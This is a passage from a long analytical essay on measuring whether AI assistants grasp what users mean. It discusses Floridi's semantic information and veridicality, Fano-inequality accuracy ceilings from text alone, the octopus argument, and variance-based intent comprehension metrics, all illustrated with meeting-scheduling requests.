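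The comparison of 0.89 with 0.75 is also less meaningful than it looks. The ranking depends on treating a share of wrong features and a share of possible situations as distances on the same scale. Squaring doesn't affect it, since any formula that falls as the distance grows would put 1/3 ahead of 1/2. If users may also have no preference about a feature, there are 27 situations instead of eight. "The user wants the meeting earlier" is true in nine of them, so its ϑ is 1/3 and it ties with the reading that has one wrong feature. With four possibilities for each feature, "earlier" would score 0.94 and rank above that reading.

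In the original eight situations, the ranking is reasonable when only one feature is missing or wrong. Leaving out the length gives a score of 0.94, and getting it wrong gives 0.89.

Floridi would not say that the false reading contains more information than "earlier", because he distinguishes being informative from being information. For true statements he calculates a quantity of information from the area under the curve 1 − x²:

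quantity = 1 − (3/2)(ϑ − ϑ³/3)

The exact description gets 1, and "earlier" gets 0.31. The false reading gets no quantity of information, because it is not information in his sense. Informativeness favours the false reading while the quantity of information favours the true one, so a tester who wanted a single score would have to choose between the two measures.

Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, criticises Floridi's theory for using a formula that gives false statements positive informativeness values, then excluding those statements with a separate requirement that information be true (the veridicality thesis). Other philosophers measure closeness to the truth without excluding false statements, so a false statement can carry information if it is nearly right.

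Floridi holds that only the true part of a useful falsehood is information. In "later, by video, 30 minutes", that part is "by video, 30 minutes". Medeiros objects that some useful falsehoods have no separable true part, such as the ideal gas model, which describes no actual gas but predicts how real gases behave. A meeting request does separate into features, but the assistant cannot extract the true part of its own reading unless it already knows which feature is wrong.

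### Is false information a kind of information?

Floridi has an argument for the veridicality thesis that doesn't depend on his measure. He imagines that the last manuscript of an ancient work states, truly, that Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome. A fire could destroy this information, and so could a copyist who scrambled the letters. Suppose the copyist instead writes that Sextus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. If false sentences count as information, the manuscript may contain just as much as before, even though the reader has lost something. Floridi concludes that a theory can account for the loss only if it counts only true content as information.

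He also argues that without some restriction, a database would become more informative with every entry, even if every second entry contradicted the one before it. He recognises that a weaker rule against inconsistency would handle that case. That rule would still allow the copyist's sentence, which is false but consistent.

Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "loss of information" can mean that the total amount falls, that the particular content disappears, or that what remains is less valuable as a source of knowledge. Someone who accepts that information can be false can say that the copyist left the amount unchanged but replaced the original content with something worse. They also imagine someone replacing every truth in a chemistry manuscript with an equally informative truth about biology. A chemist would lose everything that mattered, even though every sentence was still true.

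This reply is convincing, and it applies directly to misread requests. When an assistant turns "earlier" into "later", the amount of content stays the same, but what the user wanted to convey is lost. A truth requirement detects that error. It doesn't detect the error when an assistant reduces a request for an earlier video call to "the user wants a video call". That statement is true and scores 0.75, the same as "earlier", but it omits which way to move the meeting.

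Floridi also appeals to ordinary language. In *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, Floridi (2011) compares false information to a false friend. His test is whether a phrase splits into two separate claims. A male policeman is male and is a policeman, but a false policeman is not a policeman. In Floridi's view, a falsehood about the earth's moons is likewise not information about them. Scarantino and Piccinini object that the test assumes what it is supposed to prove, since anyone who thinks information can be false will say that "false information" does split into two claims.

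Lundgren (2019), in *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?*, adds that a false alarm is still an alarm. He also considers a jury that hears two contradictory witnesses. The jury's job is to decide which testimony is true, and it would be odd to say that it must decide which is information. Similarly, we call a weather forecast information before we know whether it is correct. Under the veridicality thesis, a tester with a log of an assistant's readings could not identify which were information without first finding out what every user meant.

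A further objection is that explanations of behaviour need false information. Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, argue that the thesis is false if information is to help explain human cognition. According to Medeiros's summary, their reason is that people process information in the same way whether or not it is true. The same applies to an assistant that takes "forward" to mean Friday. It looks up Friday's free slots and sends the invitations whether the user wanted Friday or Monday, so an explanation of what it did has to mention that reading in either case. Scarantino and Piccinini make a similar argument from computer science, where the same string of digits can serve as data or as an instruction. Instructions such as "buckle up" have content but are neither true nor false. A theory that requires information to be true therefore leaves them out, although they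 make up most of what users send to an AI.

One of Floridi's main reasons for the veridicality thesis was to avoid the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox, but critics think it can be avoided without the thesis. Lundgren separates being information from being informative, so that a contradiction can be information without informing anyone. Fresco and Michael likewise argue that Bar-Hillel and Carnap's result looks paradoxical partly because people confuse these two ideas.

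The veridicality thesis also creates a paradox, which Ferguson and Lundgren each developed. Take the sentence "This is not semantic information." It is meaningful and well formed, so if it is true, it satisfies all of Floridi's conditions and is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it is not information, which makes it true. Without the truth requirement, the sentence is information and is simply false. Lundgren does not think the paradox refutes the thesis, but he argues that every solution has a drawback, such as calling a sentence meaningless when anyone can understand it. The paradox matters for the definition of information but has little bearing on calendar requests, because they don't usually include claims about whether they are information.

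Critics of the truth requirement have the stronger argument about how to use the word "information". A tester needs to describe wrong readings, compare them and explain what they led to, which is awkward to do while denying that they have any informational content. The choice matters less than the length of the dispute suggests, because both sides agree that "the user wants Friday" is false when the user wants Monday. Lundgren, one of the critics, keeps true information as a subcategory and thinks that how informative something is depends on whether it is true.

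### Who can say whether the reading is true?

Requiring that information be true gives a tester a standard of correctness, which mutual information lacks. The reversed assistant's statements about what its users want are always false, even if they follow a regular pattern. The standard also applies to a single exchange, so the tester doesn't need averages.

Dretske and Floridi disagree about lucky guesses. Suppose a user's words are completely ambiguous and an assistant correctly guesses Friday. Dretske would say that the assistant never had the information that the user wanted Friday, because the words left the probability at ½. Floridi thinks that someone who looks at a watch that stopped exactly 12 hours ago has the information about what time it is but doesn't know the time. By the same reasoning, the lucky assistant has the information about what its user wants without knowing it. Floridi's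 standard matches the definition of understanding as agreement between the intent, M, and the reading, M̂. Dretske's standard also requires that the agreement not be accidental. Someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant next week would care about Dretske's standard, although a single correct booking cannot show that the assistant meets it.

Floridi also gives an account of what makes information true. He breaks a statement down into a yes-or-no question and its answer. The context, level of detail and purpose determine what the question means. For example, "The user wants the meeting on Friday" becomes "Does the user want the meeting on Friday?" and "Yes". The answer is correct if it yields a model that can stand in for the real thing. An assistant's picture of its user's wishes would then be correct if consulting it gave the same results as asking the user. This standard is sensible,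 but checking whether an assistant meets it requires asking the user.

Sometimes there may be no single situation to compare the reading with. Medeiros argues that Floridi's distance is undefined when a description refers to nothing, as in "the present King of France", or when it doesn't fit what the speaker has in mind. For example, a user might write "cancel the budget meeting" while thinking of the two o'clock meeting, which is actually about hiring. The statement "the user wants the budget meeting cancelled" is then true if judged by the user's words, but false if judged by the meeting they had in mind. A similar problem arises when a user hasn't decided between Monday and Friday.

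Medeiros suggests rating how adequate a statement is in its context of use, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of classifying it as true or false. This resembles Abbaschian's threshold, and Medeiros also doesn't specify what counts as adequate for each task.

Floridi intended his measure to show how informative a statement is when we already know whether it is true, not to discover whether it is true. He assumes "localised omniscience", meaning complete knowledge of the situation that the statement describes. He adds in a note that people never compare a statement with reality itself, only with other statements that they take to be true. For a meeting request, the other statement is the tester's record of what the user wanted, which may be mistaken.

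## How much of what a user means can be recovered from the words alone?

A tester has to know the user's true intent to tell whether an AI misread a particular request. But a tester can estimate the minimum rate of misreadings without examining any AI. If users' words leave their intents partly uncertain, even the best possible reader will sometimes be wrong, and information theory gives an upper limit on how often it can be right.

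Cheng and Cotterell calculate this limit for readers that see only text. They again split H(M|U) into H(M|U,C), the uncertainty that remains even with context, and I(M;C|U), the uncertainty that context resolves. They assume that the first part is small in ordinary language, because people usually understand each other. If so, a person in the conversation has the context to resolve most of the uncertainty that a text-only reader is left with.

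### From uncertainty to a limit on accuracy

Fano's inequality, a standard result by the information theorist Robert Fano, relates a number of bits to how many requests a reader will get wrong.

Suppose there are K possible intents and the AI's reading is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the reading wants to find out the intent, and begins by asking whether the reading is right. The answer is worth at most H₂(e) bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. If the reading is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, there are K − 1 intents left, with at most log₂(K − 1) bits of uncertainty between them. That happens in a fraction e of cases, so on average:

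H(M|M̂) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The AI worked out its reading from the words, so by the data-processing inequality the reading leaves at least as much uncertainty about the intent as the words do. That gives:

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The left side depends only on the users and their language. If it is large, the error rate cannot be small. Cheng and Cotterell rearrange the inequality into a ceiling on accuracy:

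accuracy ≤ 1 − [H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U) − H₂(e)] / log₂(K − 1)

Since e is 1 minus the accuracy, accuracy appears on both sides, and a numerical search finds the highest value that fits. That value is the ceiling on accuracy for anything computed from the text, including the internal activations of a model with unlimited training data.

Suppose a user writes only "move Wednesday's meeting" and is equally likely to want Monday, Tuesday, Thursday or Friday. The words leave 2 bits of uncertainty, so the right side of Fano's inequality must be at least 2 bits. This happens only at an error rate of ¾, where the right side is 0.81 + ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 2 bits. Any reader with only these words will therefore have an accuracy of 25%.

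The rearranged formula works only when there are at least three possible meanings, because with two it divides by log₂(K − 1) = log₂ 1 = 0. The inequality before rearranging still works. For "forward two days", with Monday and Friday equally likely, it becomes 1 ≤ H₂(e), which is true only if the reader is wrong half the time.

The ceiling can be much higher than the accuracy any reader can reach. Suppose users write "one day" when they want Tuesday or Thursday and "two days" when they want Monday or Friday, with all four days equally common. Each wording leaves two equally likely days, so a reader can be right at most 50% of the time. But one bit of uncertainty remains, which puts the ceiling at 81%. The formula uses only the amount of uncertainty, which would also be one bit if one day were 81% likely and the other three about 6% each. A reader could then be right 81% of the time.

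### Meanings that vary continuously

Fano's inequality requires a finite list of meanings, while colours and times vary continuously. For these, Cheng and Cotterell count a reading as correct if it falls within a tolerance ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of the intent:

d(M,M̂) < ε

This is Abbaschian's threshold again. To apply Fano's inequality, they pick as many reference points as will fit at least 2ε apart and replace each intent with its nearest reference point, J. They then calculate the ceiling as before, replacing H(M|U) with H(J|U) and K with the number of reference points. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) presents the same general technique of turning a problem into a choice between hypotheses and then applying Fano's inequality.

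Cheng and Cotterell's version has a gap in its proof. They assume that any reading within ε of the intent has the same nearest reference point as the intent. This is true if the intent is itself a reference point, but it can fail if the intent is almost equally close to two reference points.

Suppose a meeting can start at any time from 1:00 to 3:00 and the tolerance is 30 minutes, so the reference points are 1:00, 2:00 and 3:00. Every user writes "about half past one", but half of them want 1:29 and the other half want 1:31. The nearest reference point, J, is therefore 1:00 for half of them and 2:00 for the rest. The words leave one bit of uncertainty about J, which gives a ceiling of 77% on accuracy. But an assistant that always books 1:30 is within a minute of what each user wants, so its accuracy is 100%.

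The ceiling for continuous meanings is therefore a guide rather than a strict limit. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) may offer a sounder way to derive it. The paper extends Fano's inequality directly to distances, without first reducing the problem to a choice between points.

### What the experiments found

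Cheng and Cotterell tested their ceilings on artificial languages, Mandarin subtitles and descriptions of colours.

The simplest artificial languages had ten equally common meanings, ten contexts and 15 words. Ten of the words had one fixed meaning each. The other five changed meaning with the context, so they revealed nothing about the meaning on their own but identified it exactly when the context was known. The researchers built six such languages, which differed in how often speakers used each kind of word, and trained a small neural network to guess the meaning from the word alone. Its accuracy rose as the words became more informative and never exceeded the ceiling.

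These languages also show that the ceiling can be well above the best possible accuracy. When speakers use fixed-meaning words 60% of the time, the formula gives a ceiling of about 80%. The best possible accuracy is 64%, because a reader can get all of the fixed-meaning words right but only a tenth of the others. Accuracy also stayed below the ceiling in each of eight other languages, whose meanings were points on a square.

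For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text and three on text and images. They recorded each model's activations as it processed a sentence and trained a small network to predict the meaning from those activations, rather than asking the model what the sentence meant. They reported the best result across all layers and settings.

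Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out, so a question that literally reads "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The dataset contained 904,996 television subtitle lines, each with one pronoun, either stated or dropped, and 20.3% of the lines dropped it. A baseline that copies the pronoun if it is stated and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. None of the six models did considerably better, and all stayed below the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

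Those accuracies are high mainly because four out of five lines contain the answer. If the baseline gets all of those lines right, it identifies only about 26% of the dropped pronouns. With a ceiling of 0.93, a reader could identify about two-thirds of them.

However, the 0.93 is not strictly a limit on the models, because the calculation distinguishes only 13 forms (the 12 pronouns and a gap) and so treats every line with a dropped pronoun as the same utterance. The models saw the whole line, which may contain other clues. A reader that sees only the gap can do no better than guess the most common dropped pronoun. If that is "I", the baseline is already as good as such a reader can be, and the difference between 0.85 and 0.93 comes from the looseness of Fano's inequality. The rest of the line helped the models little, which is more informative than the 0.93 figure. Cheng and Cotterell suggest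 that viewers rely on what they can see and what they know about the characters, but they could not check this because the dataset included neither.

The colour data came from a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip and the other tries to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and tried to predict the target's colour from the description alone. They represented each colour as three coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and all six models fell below it.

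This ceiling is also an estimate. Many descriptions occur too rarely to count, so the researchers trained a classifier on them and used its average logarithmic penalty as the remaining uncertainty. If the classifier misses clues in the words, the uncertainty looks too large and the ceiling too low. The border problem also applies. At very small tolerances, the ceiling becomes too loose to be useful, because "purple" covers many reference points but the classifier assigns it to the same one every time. This makes the word seem more precise than it is.

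For a finite list of meanings, the bound is a theorem, so no experiment could have violated it. The experiments are more useful as estimates of how much of the meaning is missing from the words. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might come closer to the ceilings, but they lacked the computing power to test any above 14 billion parameters.

### What a ceiling says about one AI

The ceiling is the same for every reader, so it doesn't measure how well a particular one did. The reversed assistant misreads every request, even though its users' words fully determine what they mean and the ceiling is 100%. The ceiling is also an average, so an assistant may still guess correctly on a request whose words don't determine what the user meant.

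If an assistant scores above the ceiling, either it has information from outside the words, such as the user's calendar, or the tester has overestimated the uncertainty. A score below the ceiling is less informative, because the assistant may have misread clear requests or the ceiling may be higher than any assistant could reach from the words alone.

Cheng and Cotterell also use a weak test of whether a model represents a meaning: whether some decoder can extract it from the activations. They call this necessary but not sufficient. The reversed assistant would pass, because a decoder could learn to undo the reversal. To show that a model uses the meaning, researchers would have to change its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

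### How context raises the ceiling

If an AI sees context as well as words, the limit on its accuracy depends on H(M|U,C) instead of H(M|U). For "forward two days", the words alone allow an accuracy of at most 50%. If the AI also knows a habit the user follows nine times in ten, the limit rises to 90%. If it can see a calendar with only one of the two days free, the limit could reach 100%.

Language normally relies heavily on context. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context is informative about meaning. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) puts the argument in formulas, under which a language needs to convey only H(M|C), the uncertainty about meaning that remains once the context is known. This is less than H(M), the uncertainty without context, and anything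 more repeats what the listener already has.

Suppose two of the four possible days are free each week, every pair is equally likely, and the user is equally likely to want either free day. The intent has 2 bits of entropy without the calendar but only 1 bit with it, so the user needs to write only "the earlier one" or "the later one". An assistant that can see the calendar can always pick the right day, but with only the words it can do no better than guess Monday for "earlier" and Friday for "later", which is right half the time.

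*Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) applies similar reasoning to single words, predicting that words with more possible meanings will occur in contexts that make them easier to predict. Speakers also seem to adjust to what they know the listener can see. In the experiments in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023), pairs of people developed artificial languages to pick out objects. When all the objects in a scene shared a colour and the sender could see the receiver's scene, the languages they developed did not encode colour.

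Users may omit something they wrongly think an AI can see, so a request such as "the later one" can be clear to the user but ambiguous to the AI. Cheng and Cotterell's model excludes this situation by assuming a shared context. In practice, the most an AI can recover of what a user means depends on the context it actually has.

The model also covers only one turn. Earlier requests, stored preferences and replies to clarifying questions give the AI more information, which on average never increases uncertainty about the intent. The best possible accuracy therefore can't fall as a conversation continues, as long as the intent stays the same, though an actual AI may use the information poorly.

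Giving a model more to go on than the user's current words can bring only modest gains. *AskStream* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about streaming video, compared models with and without a memory of earlier turns. Memory improved scores by 4.40 and 5.38 points on two kinds of uncertainty about the user, but made little difference when the uncertainty was about the video. Letting the model ask for information up to 16 times instead of once also helped, but performance levelled off at about 52%.

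An AI may give no sign that it lacks the context it needs. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the relevant context from 400 question-answering cases and sampled the model's answers. In 43.8% of the cases, the answers began to vary. In 10.2%, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, although it had answered correctly with the context. These questions had known answers, unlike requests with uncertain intent. But an assistant that always takes "forward" to mean Friday behaves similarly, and its consistency doesn't mean that the words were clear.

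*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) divides the expected error of the best possible prediction into the part that learning the user's intent would remove and the part that would remain. The removable part was the best signal of requests that left something out, and the remaining part was the best signal of wrong predictions on familiar kinds of input. The split resembles Cheng and Cotterell's, but it concerns uncertainty about the outcome, so not knowing whether the user meant Monday or Friday adds nothing to the expected error if both would lead to the same answer.

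Gang Peng makes the stronger claim in *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) that no model can recover an omitted detail if it is private, meaning that the model cannot predict it from the prompt and its training. This follows from the data-processing inequality, but the definition of "private" already assumes nearly the whole conclusion. Peng's data are more interesting because they suggest that evaluators overlook the loss. In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), Peng removed one detail at a time from detailed prompts and had an AI judge score the outputs. Among 1,440 Chinese outputs, 25.7% got full marks overall but scored below 0.8 for coverage of the original intent, as did 58.6% of 634 English outputs. Two human raters gave 25 of these outputs an average of 3.12 out of 5. But they also gave an average of only 3.90 to outputs with good coverage and full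 marks from the AI judge, so more than half of the gap between the human and AI scores may reflect stricter marking by the humans. Peng's prediction that removing a detail would lower the coverage score held in only 17% of comparisons in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that omitted details are usually lost. Peng co-founded Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, which develops tools for writing structured prompts, and the evidence comes entirely from four companion studies by Peng. For one of them, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), Peng used the lateni.com platform to expand prompts and relied on a single AI judge.

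### The octopus argument

Cheng and Cotterell's result belongs to an older debate about whether a system can learn meaning from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it cannot if it is given only text. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression, or M from U in the terms used here.

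In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot help.

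Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model of the time, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice in reply to such a message, but they are not a clean test of the argument because developers now also train leading models on human judgements and other information from outside the text, as Cheng and Cotterell point out. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with such data.

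The octopus has never seen a message paired with what its sender meant, so it can't learn what even the clearest sentence refers to. Cheng and Cotterell's bound reflects a different limit, since they trained their decoders on exactly such pairs and the bound still applied. An octopus that had lived on the islands for years and spoke perfect English would still not know whether "forward two days" meant Monday or Friday. The bound doesn't prevent a reader from understanding "move it to Friday", because those words leave almost no uncertainty about what the sender meant.

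Several replies to Bender and Koller hold that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models' numerical representations of words can be matched to vision models' representations of images well enough to find visual concepts from text alone. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the broader idea that relations between words mirror relations between things. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that a perfect model of text would reveal which sentences imply which others, provided the writers followed basic principles of cooperative communication.

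These replies mostly concern conventional meaning, which Bender and Koller define as what stays constant across an expression's uses. A model could learn from text that "forward" has two uses, and how common each is, and still be unable to tell which one a particular user intends.

Dependence on context also makes conventional meaning harder to recover from words alone. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The answers stand in for clues in text, such as a line of program code asserting that two things are equal. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions so that equal ones can always be recognised as equal.

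If every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, the learner can always succeed. It searches all possible expressions in a fixed order for the first one equal to the given expression, and uses that one's position in the list as the representation. Like mutual information, this standard of success ignores which label goes with which meaning, so a learner that swapped Monday and Friday throughout would still meet it.

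If the values of expressions depend on context, the task can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number k, which may be infinite. One expression in these languages is true whenever a number n in the surrounding text is less than k. The learner can test any finite number of values of n, but if the expression is true for all of them, k might be infinite or just above the largest n tested, so the learner can't tell how the expression behaves for larger values.

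Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) report a related finding in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. Trained models learned relations of meaning in artificial languages whose expressions had fixed values, but did worse when the values depended on context.

Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, and add that their impossibility result would hold even if the learner's questions revealed what speakers intended. But the result requires infinitely many possibilities. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find where the expression changes by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about log₂ n questions. A calendar request has only a few possible days, and if the choice is between Monday and Friday, one answer from the user settles it.

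## Can a test show whether a model follows the user's intent or the wording?

A ceiling on accuracy doesn't show how well a particular model uses the words it gets. A tester could find out by asking the model for the same thing in different words, then for different things in nearly the same words, and seeing which changes affect its responses. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this idea into a measurement. They argue that a single good answer proves little, because the model may have responded to familiar wording without working out what the user wanted.

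### Same intent, same responses

By their definition, a model understands users' intent if it meets two conditions:

- Consistency: when two prompts express the same intent, the model's responses to them have the same distribution.
- Sensitivity: when two prompts express different intents, the distributions differ.

The conditions concern distributions because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. Kunievsky and Evans apply them to values that an evaluator gives the responses, rather than to the text itself, because "3" and "three" answer a sum equally well. The evaluator also decides which prompts share an intent.

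The definition assigns exactly one intent to each prompt, so the test doesn't cover ambiguous requests such as "move Wednesday's meeting forward two days".

Sensitivity also seems too strict a requirement, because different questions can have the same answer. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the Louvre in?" should both get "Paris". Kunievsky and Evans avoid this problem by defining an intent as the distribution of responses that the user wants. They give the example of two prompts, one to output 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the other to output 1 if a number drawn between −1 and 1 is positive and 0 if it is negative. They count these as the same intent because both should produce a 1 half the time.

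They also write that two prompts have the same intent if the model reliably produces the same distribution of outputs for both. Taken literally, this definition would let every model pass, because the model's own responses would determine which prompts count as equivalent. Their experiments avoid this circularity by fixing the intents in advance.

### Splitting up the variation

Real models rarely meet either condition exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how much of the variation in a model's responses comes from each source. For numerical responses v, the variance splits into three parts:

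Var(v) = Var(E[v|M]) + E[Var(E[v|U] | M)] + E[Var(v|U)]

E[v|M] is the average response to an intent, and E[v|U] is the average response to one particular wording of it. The first part is the variation between intents, the second is between wordings of the same intent, and the third is between repeated responses to the same wording. Dividing each part by the total gives an intent share, a phrasing share and a residual share, which add up to 1.

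Suppose users ask an assistant how many minutes to allow for either a budget meeting or a hiring meeting. Each question has two wordings, and the assistant answers each wording twice:

| Meeting | Wording | Responses | Average for the wording | Average for the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | "How long will it take?" | 26, 42 | 34 | 40 |
| Budget | "How much time should I allow?" | 38, 54 | 46 | 40 |
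| Hiring | "How long will it take?" | 46, 62 | 54 | 60 |
| Hiring | "How much time should I allow?" | 58, 74 | 66 | 60 |

The overall average is 50 minutes. Each meeting's average is 10 minutes from it, which gives a variance of 10² = 100. Each wording's average is 6 minutes from its meeting's average, which adds 6² = 36, and each response is 8 minutes from its wording's average, which adds 8² = 64. The total variance is 200, so the intent share is 50%, the phrasing share 18% and the residual share 32%.

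To summarise these, Kunievsky and Evans first divide the intent share by the sum of the intent and phrasing shares. Here that is 50 ÷ 68 = 0.74. Their Intent Comprehension Index is the harmonic mean of this ratio and the intent share, which simplifies to:

index = 2 × intent share / (1 + intent share + phrasing share)

The example scores 0.60. The index reaches 1 only if intent accounts for all the variation. It also falls more when responses vary with wording than when they vary at random. If the phrasing share were 32% and the residual share 18%, the index would fall to 0.55.

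Variance doesn't suit categories such as Monday and Friday, because any numbers assigned to them would be arbitrary. For these, Kunievsky and Evans split the entropy of the response instead:

H(A) = I(M;A) + I(U;A|M) + H(A|U,M)

In the entropy version, the intent share is based on I(M;A), the mutual information between the intent and the response. I(U;A|M) measures how much the wording helps predict the response once the intent is known, and H(A|U,M) is the uncertainty that remains when both are known. Because the intent can affect the response only through the words, I(M;A) and I(U;A|M) add up to I(U;A), the central measure in Bai's theory. The entropy version adds the intent, which Bai left out, by splitting I(U;A) into a part that follows the intent and a part that follows the phrasing.

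### What the models did

Kunievsky and Evans used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 24 estimation questions on each of five topics: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had a blank with 12 possible fillings, each serving as a separate intent. One question asked how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of some activity, such as walking, yoga or reading. The researchers chose questions without a single known answer because the method needs some variation in the answers to divide up.

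GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. At least one was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, whose structures differ greatly from English. GPT-4.1 then rejected any version whose meaning it judged to have changed. From 500 paraphrases of each question, the researchers kept the 10 that differed most from one another. They gave every prompt to five models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, aiming for 25 usable responses per prompt from each model, and collected 1,772,492 responses in all.

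Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smaller Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% in answers from the three larger models, Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and Llama 70B. Most of the variation in the smaller models' answers was residual. On a question about how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, 93% of the variation in Llama 3B's answers was residual and 3% came from the time asked about. On a question about waiting times, intent accounted for 76% of the variation in Llama 70B's answers.

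The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. One question asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours and others often produced more than 100, and phrasing accounted for 69% of the variation on that question. The smaller models had a better ratio of intent to phrasing, but Kunievsky and Evans warn against reading this as better understanding, since answers that barely depend on the request will also barely depend on its wording.

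Larger models scored higher on the index, but the difference between 12 and 70 billion parameters was modest. Training may matter as much as size, since the two families' developers trained them differently.

The phrasing share is less certain than the intent share. It averages 16% across the models in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another, although both figures come from the same type of statistical model. The intent share is about 39% in both checks.

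Kunievsky and Evans tried the entropy version on bank loans. The models approved or rejected 12 invented applicants and, in a separate task, rated their risk from 1 to 5. Each task used 10 paraphrases of the bank's instructions. The small Llama models often changed their decisions even when the applicant and the instructions stayed the same. The Gemma models' decisions mostly followed the applicant's profile. Llama 70B's did too, but some paraphrases consistently shifted its decisions, so an applicant's result could depend on how the bank worded its instructions. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that wording can matter more for the ratings, where the line between a 3 and a 4 is unclear.

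The loan example also uses the word "intent" loosely. The bank always wants an assessment of the applicant, and only the facts about the applicant change. Likewise, a question about walking and one about yoga state their difference outright. A high intent share shows that a model uses the content of a request. A model must do this to understand a user, but doing so is easier than working out what the user left unsaid.

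### A model that swaps intents

Both conditions compare a model's responses with one another, not with what the user wanted. If the assistant gave the hiring figures when users asked about the budget meeting, and vice versa, the shares and the index would stay the same, just as relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged.

The categorical version can even rank a worse assistant above a better one. Suppose users want Monday or Friday equally often, and half of each group name the day while the other half write "two days earlier" or "two days later":

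| Assistant | Requests read correctly | Intent share | Phrasing share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request correctly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverses every request | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads named days correctly but reverses "earlier" and "later" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks a day at random | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The assistant that gets everything wrong has a perfect intent share, while the one that reverses only "earlier" and "later" has an intent share of zero. But a model is much more likely to misunderstand particular words than to book Monday whenever someone writes "Friday". Paraphrases can expose such a misunderstanding if some of them use the word and others avoid it. The test then shows that something is wrong, but not which wordings the assistant misread.

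Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, found a similar gap in an experiment based on a board game. Seven language models had to convey a hidden pair of objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu, such as a size. Huynh scored each model in three ways, which gave 21 results. In all 21, the choice depended reliably on the objects, but in eight, Huynh's measure of how the model chose couldn't distinguish its choices from random ones. In five, the models described the objects worse than random choices would have. The models were choosing messages rather than interpreting them, but the experiment shows that a response can depend reliably on the input without being useful.

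### Why measure consistency, and what correctness adds

Kunievsky and Evans leave correctness out because they want to separate understanding from knowledge. They imagine a model that has seen only economic data from 2020. If users asked it about 2023 in several ways, it might give the same outdated figures each time. The answers would be wrong, but their consistency would suggest the model was responding to the question rather than its wording.

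However, consistency doesn't establish whether understanding or knowledge is at fault. A model that misread "2023" as "2020" would give the same outdated figures.

In an appendix, Kunievsky and Evans explain how to account for correctness. The evaluator scores each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then works out how much of the variation in those scores comes from intent and how much from phrasing. For the assistant that reverses "earlier" and "later", the phrasing share is 100%, so the evaluator knows to look at the wording. With these scores, a high intent share is a bad sign. For example, if an assistant always books Friday, all its errors fall on users who want Monday, so the intent share is 100%.

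The split still can't distinguish the perfect assistant from the fully reversed one, because neither varies in correctness. The tester has to compare their average scores, which are 100% and 0%. The split helps explain errors that a model makes only some of the time. If several answers would do, the tester can accept any of them or give partial credit.

### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

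The phrasing share is meaningful only if the paraphrases express the same intent. Two people compared 200 of them with the originals. One judged that 95% kept the meaning, and the other 91%. Together they marked 25 as changed, but they agreed on only three of these. It can evidently be hard to tell whether two questions ask for exactly the same thing.

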